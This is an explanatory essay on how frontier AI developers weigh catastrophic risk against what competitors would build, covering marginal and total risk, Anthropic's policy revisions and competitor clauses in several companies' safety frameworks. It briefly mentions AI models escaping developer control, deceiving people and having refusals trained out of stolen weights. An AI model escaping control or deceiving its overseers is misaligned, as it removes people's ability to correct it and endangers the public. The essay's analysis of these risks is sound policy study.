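# Judging a frontier AI developer's risk by what its competitors would build

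## What it means to judge risk against what rivals would build

Companies that build the most capable AI models acknowledge that those models could contribute to a catastrophe, and many publish rules for keeping the chance low. When deciding how strict to be, some also consider what other companies have built or will soon build, and ask whether the world would be any safer if they alone held back. These companies are measuring their risk against a competitor baseline, a point of comparison that includes their rivals' models.

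### The companies and their rules

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines the term more precisely as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*. A frontier developer is "large" under the law if it also has annual revenue above $500 million.

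A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. Many frameworks have an if-then structure. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says stronger protection becomes necessary. The "then" is a set of safeguards, which companies also call mitigations, to lower the risk from a model that has reached the threshold.

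One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company promises safeguards for these models, including automatic filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users who need them, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy).

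Definitions of catastrophic harm vary. Anthropic means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the harm must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, so applying its definition involves comparing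 what a model provides with what already exists.

### Absolute, marginal and total risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five common technical meanings of "risk" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, and two of them matter for comparing companies. Risk can mean the probability of an unwanted event, or it can mean the statistical expectation of harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possible harms. Expected harms are more convenient because they sum exactly, so three units from one firm and eight from another make eleven. Probabilities sum only roughly. Two independent 3% chances of disaster make a 5.9% chance of at least one disaster, rather than 6%, and the gap widens as the chances grow.

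Absolute risk is the total chance of severe harm from a model, or from all models together. Marginal risk is the risk in a situation that includes the model or developer, minus the risk in a stated baseline situation that does not. If a chatbot explains a step in making a toxin, and a textbook in any university library explains it equally well, the marginal risk of the answer is close to zero, however dangerous the toxin is.

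Before developers used rivals' models as a baseline for marginal risk, they would compare, for example, a person who has the model with a person who has only a search engine or only the AI models of 2023. Williams and colleagues consider this practice generally sensible. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data for estimating their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when both underlying figures are uncertain. They worry specifically about using a competitor's model as the baseline.

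Total risk, which some companies call ecosystem risk, is the absolute risk from all developers' systems together. This is the risk the public is exposed to, since an engineered epidemic does the same harm whichever developer's model helped design the pathogen.

A developer that aims to limit the absolute risk from its own models can end up with very different rules from one that aims to limit the total risk from all developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional risk management as a process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then analyses the risk and reduces it until it meets them. Anthropic's earlier policy roughly followed this approach. The company promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers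 did the same. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise, arguing that what matters to society is the risk from the whole ecosystem. It still promises to say so when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

### A worked example

For a whole company, the comparison comes down to one subtraction:

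**marginal risk = total risk with the developer − total risk without it**

A hypothetical firm's systems carry 3 points of risk, where a point is a fixed amount of expected harm. Without the firm, its rivals' systems would carry 10 points. With the firm in the market, the rivals' risk may be lower, perhaps because some of their customers have moved to the firm's safer product or because the rivals have copied its precautions. If the rivals' risk falls to 6, the total is 3 + 6 = 9, which is one point less than the 10 without the firm, so the firm's marginal risk is minus 1. If it falls only to 8, the total is 11 and the marginal risk is plus 1.

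| Firm's own risk | Rivals' risk with the firm present | Total with the firm | Total without the firm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 10 | +4 |

The first column is the same in every row because the firm's models, filters and security don't change, yet its presence lowers total risk in one row and raises it in another. Its presence lowers total risk only if it reduces its rivals' risk by more than 3 points, and that reduction is an estimate about other firms. In the last row, the firm's arrival has pushed its rivals to hurry, so it adds more to total risk than its own systems carry.

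The 10 is even less certain than the 6 or the 8, because it is a counterfactual. It estimates what would have happened had the firm acted otherwise, which nobody can observe while the firm is in business. If the true figure were 8, the first row's minus 1 would become plus 1. So even if a firm could measure its own 3 points perfectly, which no firm can, it could still not know whether its marginal risk was positive or negative.

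### Accepting an option

The idea behind the subtraction is older than the AI industry. Regulators of nuclear power and toxic chemicals had long hoped for a single number for the level of risk below which a technology could go ahead. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that no all-purpose number exists. They argued that deciding whether a risk is acceptable means choosing between alternatives, and that the choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs the chooser considers. The same researchers also wrote the standard book on the subject, *Acceptable Risk*, first published in 1981.

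People accept options along with their risks. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, gives the example of driving. Someone who decides to drive somewhere accepts the drive, including the risk of a crash, to get there. The same person might take a bigger risk to pass a slow car, or might reduce the risk by waiting to drive home until well after the bars have closed, if waiting is little trouble. No single level of acceptable risk would explain all three choices.

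This supports a developer's case for considering what its rivals would do. If a risk's acceptability depends on the alternatives, a company deciding whether to build a model ought to ask what happens if it doesn't. In a crowded field, part of the answer is that others build one anyway.

Fischhoff cautions, however, that risks people accept as part of the best available option "need not be acceptable in any absolute sense". He notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, prefers the word "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off comes along. In the worked example, subtracting one total from the other shows that 9 is better than 10, but not whether anyone should have to live with 9.

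The comparison also depends on who lists the options. Fischhoff and colleagues found that in many decisions about acceptable risk, the controlling factor is how the problem is defined, including which options are considered. A frontier developer explaining its own conduct usually chooses the options itself, and it often lists only two, building carefully or leaving careless firms to build without it. If the total risk is 9 with the careful firm and 10 without it, building looks safer. But suppose a law holding every firm to the same safeguards would reduce the total to 4. The risk with the careful firm building is then more than twice what it could be. The developer can reply that it has no power to pass laws, which is a fair answer about what it should do now but a weaker one about whether the resulting risk is acceptable, since the person asking may well be able to influence the law by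 voting.

The subtraction also combines everyone's risk into one total, which Fischhoff objected to. By his test, a technology's risk is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. A fall in the total from 10 to 9 does not meet that test by itself, because someone who gains nothing from AI still bears a share of the remaining risk.

### Two arguments that are easy to confuse

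Developers and their defenders use the competitor baseline in two arguments, a narrow one about a particular safeguard and a broad one about whether the developer should be at the frontier at all.

In the narrow argument, a developer's model has a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and a rival then releases an equally capable model without one. Anyone who wants to make a weapon can use the rival's model, so the first developer's filter prevents very little, and the developer may relax it. Several safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, a provision that permits some version of this step. Williams and colleagues grant that the reasoning is intuitively reasonable but point out that it rests on conditions that may not hold. For instance, a would-be attacker may not know about the rival's model.

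The worked example can be extended to cover this case. In the row where the firm carries 3 points of risk and its rivals carry 8, the total is 11. If the firm drops its biology filter, its own risk rises to 5. If the extra 2 points come entirely from people who would otherwise have used a rival's model, the rivals' share falls to 6 and the total stays at 11. The marginal risk of dropping the filter is then zero, even though the firm's own systems have become much more dangerous. If half of the extra risk instead comes from people who would never have found the rival's model, the rivals' share falls only to 7 and the total rises to 12.

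People who make the broad argument say that total risk is lower because the developer is at the frontier. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Its chief executive supplies two premises for the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that when many actors can build it, how they do so matters enormously. Even if both are true, they show only that a careful developer is better than a careless one in the same place, not that adding a careful developer to a field of careless ones reduces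 the risk from the others by more than the risk it adds.

Someone can accept either argument without the other. A critic who believes that Anthropic or OpenAI has sped up a dangerous race may still agree that a particular filter is now pointless because anyone can download a model that answers the same questions. And someone who thinks a careful developer does good by being at the frontier has a reason to object when that developer relaxes a safeguard, since its carefulness was the reason for wanting it at the frontier.

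The two arguments also need different evidence. To support the narrow one, a developer must show that a rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected, and that dropping its own safeguard would leave total risk about the same. The first claim compares two existing products, and outsiders with enough access could check it. The broad argument depends on how the whole industry would have developed without one of its members.

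The narrow and broad arguments also make different assumptions about rivals. The narrow argument takes rivals' conduct as fixed, and the developer adjusts to it. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and "unavoidably" implies that Anthropic cannot influence those risks. The broad argument, in the form where a careful developer raises standards across the industry, assumes that what the developer does changes what its rivals do. Both assumptions can hold, but only for different things. Rivals might copy a cheap safety technique and ignore an expensive one. A developer that relies on both arguments could then lead on the first and forgo the second, but it would have to say which safeguards belong in which group, and why.

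## The case that a careful developer at the frontier lowers total risk

By its chief executive's account, the broad argument is why Anthropic exists. Amodei describes wondering, long before he co-founded the company, whether to work on AI at all. He came to think that a company building the technology carefully could reduce the risk from everyone's models as well as its own, leaving total risk lower than if the company had never existed. The argument has four premises:

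1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this one does, and about as soon.
2. The danger depends heavily on how carefully they build it, and this developer is more careful than its rivals.
3. From the frontier, a careful developer can do things that make everyone's AI safer, and it can't do them nearly as well from anywhere else.
4. Those things lower total risk by more than the developer's own models, and any haste it causes, add to it.

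If all four hold, the developer's withdrawal would leave the world less safe.

### The premises in their holders' words

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, disagrees. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Both could be right, since the first premise covers only what happens if one company withdraws, and a government might be able to halt the whole race even though no single company can.

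It matters whether powerful AI would really arrive "about as soon" if one company withdrew. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). So if one company's withdrawal delayed powerful AI by a year, that would be a strong reason to withdraw. It is easier to believe that withdrawal would cause little delay when the company is in fifth place than when it is the leader, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning.

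For the second premise, Amodei argues that developers' choices affect the odds of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

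Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If he's right, a careful developer and a careless one could both fail, and replacing the careless one with the careful one would do little good.

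The third premise covers research, example and law. Of the three, research most clearly requires strong models. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A company that left the frontier would have to study older models or ask its rivals for access.

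Access may become easier to get, though. The first step in Amodei's September plan is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its training processes as well as its finished models, and Anthropic has committed to this. Researchers with that access could do some of the same work without building models themselves, but only as much as the company allowed.

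Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean leading by example. A company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition then spreads it. He insists that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar pressure from customers and the press. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

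Anthropic (2026) credits its safety framework with helping to inform both legislation in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of the framework's current version, suggests why a developer might have more influence on such rules than an outsider. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so it's much easier for them to require something a leading company already does.

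Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is the main difficulty for the fourth premise. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example induces rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. In the worked example, the firm had to cut its rivals' risk by more than 3 points, after counting any risk added by extra haste. Amodei answers that the company's record validates the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That would be good evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't show whether the risk from other developers fell.

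### The promise Anthropic dropped

For more than two years, Anthropic's unconditional promise about its own models' risk could conflict with the broad argument that a careful developer at the frontier lowers total risk. The promise, as worded in May 2025, covered training as well as deployment. To keep it, Anthropic might have had to stop while other developers carried on, which according to the argument could have made the world less safe. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3 but kept the argument.

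In the introduction to that version, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, a situation in which people or companies acting separately end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. It fears that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In the latest version, from July 2026, Anthropic still concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but judges it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals.

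Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The two differ greatly for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It also recommends controls on internal use that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced alone.

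This part of the policy became relevant within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic gave further reasons for the change when it announced version 3. Its tests could no longer show that its models' biological risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either, so its case for urging others to act was weak. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the old policy's safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable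 state hackers is "currently not possible".

The last of these reasons doesn't justify continuing by itself. If no company can make a certain kind of model safe enough, no company can build it without breaking the old promise. The old promise already covered that case, because it committed the company to stopping. To justify continuing when it can't meet the standard, Anthropic also needs the first premise, that others would continue regardless.

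After dropping the promise, Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026 to make clear that it might pause development or deployment even where its remaining commitments don't require it. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This challenges the broad argument much less than a halt to training would, because a company can still train and study models that it doesn't release.

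### Karnofsky's defence

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and spent about a year pushing for the change. He defends it in his own name rather than the company's and takes significant responsibility for it.

Karnofsky's main complaint about the old promise is that it distorted Anthropic's work. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then, such as protection against theft by states, unless the company paused, possibly for years. Everyone involved knew that declaring a model past a threshold could badly damage the company. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't reached the thresholds, although he doesn't think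 anyone made an unreasonable call. Ambitious but achievable goals had worked much better. For example, the policy got busy teams across the company to cooperate on filters against biological misuse, and he doubts that the filters would have become so robust without something like it.

Karnofsky thinks that one developer stopping alone would usually fail to help, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. For example, Anthropic turned on stronger biological protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He predicts that a company that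 stopped at such a point would look alarmist and would probably make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire.

Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and that it doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. That is hard to reconcile with the introduction to the policy he helped write, which describes a collective action problem, where companies would all gain from an agreement to hold back if they could trust each other to keep it. If the introduction is right, a credible agreement among developers might remove the reason for dropping the promise. If Karnofsky is right, some developers wouldn't want the agreement, and governments would have to impose it.

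The change angered people who had understood the old policy as binding, including some who said Anthropic employees had described it to them that way. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression, but says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that METR's original proposal had an escape clause for a developer whose rivals raced ahead. A developer using that clause was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too dire, given how hard it is to show that a model is dangerous.

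He answers several other objections. Some people wanted Anthropic to wait to revise its promise until the promise actually forced it to stop. He says that abandoning a commitment at the last moment would send other companies a worse signal than revising it on principle. Others think a pause could work as an alarm. He says that it might, and that Anthropic may one day be right to pause alone, but he doesn't trust anyone to write down the right conditions in advance. Others worry that regulators will now dismiss the industry-wide recommendations as empty talk. He replies that companies were never going to follow them alone, so regulators may as well know it. He hopes they will conclude that they can't leave the matter to companies.

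Two of the critics' objections challenge the premises themselves. One is that a developer is careful only as long as it acts carefully. If it loosens its limits to keep up with a careless competitor, it becomes less careful, so the second premise gets weaker each time the company acts on the first. The other is that political will partly depends on what leading developers say, so they make a pause less likely when they tell the public it is infeasible. Karnofsky maintains that Anthropic has not said it will go ahead whatever the risk, and that it would have to explain itself publicly if it went ahead with a high-risk system.

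Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument more bluntly to *Time* magazine. As Futurism quotes him, the company felt that stopping training models "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

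Kaplan's claim is weaker than Amodei's. If nobody would benefit from Anthropic stopping, its marginal risk could be exactly zero, as in the second row of the worked example. That answers someone who wants the company to stop, but it doesn't give a reason to have founded it. Amodei's claim requires the situation in the first row, where the company's presence lowers total risk.

### When the rivals are states

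The rivals Amodei has in mind are often governments. He wrote in September that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This changes the second premise, because what developers want then matters as well as how careful they are. A careless company is dangerous because its model might escape control or help a terrorist. An authoritarian government could use even a perfectly controlled model to oppress its own citizens or dominate other countries.

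This version is a better argument for a country staying at the frontier than for any particular company doing so. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be at the frontier, and many of Anthropic's researchers and much of its computing power would probably go to American competitors. China would gain only to the extent that Anthropic's absence slowed American progress as a whole. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about authoritarian states and still think the United States would be better off with one fewer frontier developer.

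In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination. He adds that if AI does become powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control its own AI.

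Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants nearly the opposite policy, although he too takes the possibility of losing to China seriously. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

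The two men disagree about how China would respond to a pause and how much time safety requires. Amodei doesn't treat Chinese conduct as completely fixed either. In the last step of his September plan, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

### What would make each premise false

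Some premises are forecasts about other people, and some are claims a developer makes about itself. The table splits the second and third premises because each contains more than one kind of claim.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Others would build powerful AI about as soon | Forecast about rivals | Rivals would slow down too, or the withdrawal would delay them long enough for safety work to benefit |
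| Care greatly reduces the danger | Claim about the technology | Even the most careful methods leave most of the risk in place |
| This developer is more careful, and will stay so | Claim about itself, compared with rivals | Its safeguards are no better than theirs, or it relaxes them under competitive pressure |
| It needs to be at the frontier to do its safety work | Claim about itself | Outsiders with good access, or a company slightly behind, could do most of the same work |
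| Rivals and lawmakers follow its example | Forecast about others | They ignore it, or would have done the same things anyway |
| The reduction outweighs the risk it adds | Both | Its own risk plus the haste it causes exceeds the reduction |
| An authoritarian state would otherwise get there first, with worse results | Forecast about governments | Other democratic developers would keep the lead, or the state would accept a verifiable slowdown |

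Amodei accepts one of these tests, the second row, for his own company. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it wasn't possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". Stopping is the right response in that case, since a careful developer has little to offer if care doesn't work. A company that applied the first row in the same way would also stop if it learned that its rivals would stop with it. Karpf provides a little evidence on whether Anthropic's rivals would, noting that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal to slow down. But approving of a joint slowdown requires very little of them, and Anthropic can't infer from either man's approval what his company would do if Anthropic went first.

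## Company rules that allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker

A developer that stays at the frontier still has to decide how strictly to protect each model, and under the narrow argument it could relax a safeguard when a rival's is weaker. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 had left themselves some room to do this: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI also had a framework by then, but it isn't among the six.

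Anthropic and OpenAI commit to safeguards but include exceptions that allow them to drop one because of a rival's conduct. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider rivals earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguard. The difference matters to outsiders because a company that uses an exception has to go back on a promise, while a company that finds its model below a threshold has nothing to announce.

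### Anthropic's exception, 2023 to 2025

The earliest of these provisions was very narrow. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that the actor would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help to stop them. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

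That isn't really the marginal risk argument, because Anthropic would have been taking a risk to defend against someone else, and even a large risk could have been justified if taking it prevented a larger catastrophe.

Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor or close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also gave a different reason, that the extra risk from its own models would be "small" in such a world. It replaced its earlier promise to consult the authorities before loosening safeguards with a promise to press for American regulation that would bring the total risk down to an acceptable level.

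The phrase about being on track is hard to reconcile with that reason, because a model that a rival hasn't finished can't yet help anyone make a weapon. If Anthropic had lowered its safeguards at that point, its model would have been the only poorly protected one of its kind until the rival caught up, which could have added substantial risk.

Anthropic didn't draw much attention to the change. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eleven notable changes made in October 2024, but not the widening of the competitor clause. In the same entry, Anthropic did say it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The wider clause stayed in the policy through the May 2025 revision.

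### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The second, from April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. It applies when another developer's model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two thresholds, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models, on these conditions:

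- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has arisen.
- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's exception is considerably tighter than Anthropic's from 2024. A forecast about a rival isn't enough to invoke it, and OpenAI has to tell the public what it has done.

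The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least protected developer, which would make its model the obvious choice for an attacker and give every other company with a similar clause a reason to invoke that clause. But the condition doesn't ensure strong safeguards, because one careless developer is enough to trigger the exception, and OpenAI then only has to do better than that developer.

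Suppose that 100 people try to get help with a biological weapon from OpenAI's model, and that its filters stop 95 of them. All 95 then try a careless rival, whose filters stop one attempt in five. The rival helps 76 of them, so 81 of the original 100 get help from one model or the other. Now suppose OpenAI relaxes its filters until they stop only 25 people. It is still more protective than the rival, but it helps 75 people and the rival helps 20 of the remaining 25, so the total rises from 81 to 95.

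So relaxing the filters makes a difference even though everyone who fails with OpenAI goes straight to the rival, because the rival's weak filters still stop some of them. If half of those people never tried the rival, the total would roughly double, from 43 to 85. Only if the rival had no working filters at all, and everyone knew to go there, would OpenAI's choice make no difference. The second condition therefore has to do most of the work, and it depends on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to settle this before it could apply the test, and that the frameworks don't explain how companies would carry out any part of the assessment. (Whether a company can assess a rival's safeguards at all is a separate difficulty.)

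Of the six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they want this freedom. OpenAI says a rival's poorly protected model would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk. Neither company mentions money. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about falling behind, since safeguards are expensive and take time, though they add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Such a motive doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, but it gives a company a reason to want it to be. Under OpenAI's clause, the company itself judges whether overall risk would rise.

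### Google DeepMind's two wordings

Google DeepMind's clause has become narrower. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, didn't mention rivals' models. The second, from February 2025, said that the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This applied to nearly everything in the document, so the framework, read literally, described what Google DeepMind would do if others did the same.

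The company removed that line in September 2025, leaving a provision about security against the theft of a model's weights. Under that provision, Google DeepMind may adjust the level of security if its model isn't meaningfully more capable than "other publicly available models that have weaker security".

The narrow argument is more persuasive here than it is for filters. A thief capable of breaking into Google would presumably steal a similar model from somewhere easier, or download an open-weight model if one is good enough. But a model can be "publicly available" without its weights being available. When people use a model through a company's website, the company can watch what they do and block some of it. A thief who has the weights can run the model in private and train the refusals out of it. So an equally good public chatbot doesn't make theft harmless unless its weights are also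 easy to get.

### Comparisons built into a threshold

Meta's February 2025 framework defines danger partly by what rivals' models can do. It sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular threat scenario, such as a biological attack. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the scenario wouldn't happen without "this particular model". Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this in practice.

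Read literally, the test restrains only the first company to release a model that can guide a given attack. Once a second company releases such a model, an attacker who lacked one could use the other. Neither model then uniquely enables the attack, so neither is critical, even though nobody could have carried it out before the two releases.

Meta also weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release one that falls below the critical threshold. Williams and colleagues note that this could make Meta more willing to release models with lighter safeguards, and that other companies that measure themselves against Meta's models could then relax their own safeguards.

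Microsoft and Amazon, which published their first frameworks in the same month, both compare a model with what is already available. Microsoft considers "the marginal capability uplift" a model provides over other available tools and information, including existing open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives a material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models. Neither company explains the comparison in much detail, so it is unclear how often it would change a decision.

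For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic compares what a well-resourced team could do using the model with what the same team could do if the best AI models available were, for example, those of 2023. A rival's release this year therefore can't keep an Anthropic model below the threshold.

| Provision | What sets it off | What the company may do | Conditions attached |
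|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Loosen its restrictions | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Press for US regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field don't adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own protocols | None given |
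| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | A model adds little to what already exists | Treat the model as less dangerous | None given |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model reaches High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, tell the public, stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model is much like public ones with weaker security | Adjust its level of security | None given |
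| Anthropic, current version | Industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it relies partly on marginal risk | Go ahead with development or deployment | Four additional disclosures, plus approval by its board and trust if the argument plays a major role |

All six companies adopted their broader wordings between October 2024 and April 2025. Before that, Anthropic's emergency exception had been the only one.

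### Anthropic's present rules

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, for the reasons given in the previous section. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The company no longer makes unconditional promises about how safe its future models will be, so this version has no clause for lowering a required safeguard.

For today's biological safeguards, the new policy is actually firmer than the old one. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its filters against chemical and biological misuse, and it lists this among the things it expects to do whatever other companies do. Under the 2024 clause it could have weakened those filters in response to a careless rival. (An appendix on competitors works in the opposite direction, with promises to keep up with rivals who are safer.)

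Comparison with rivals now enters through Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Extra rules apply if Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then also report:

1. what it knows about how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors;
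2. how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
3. what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or from advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy;
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

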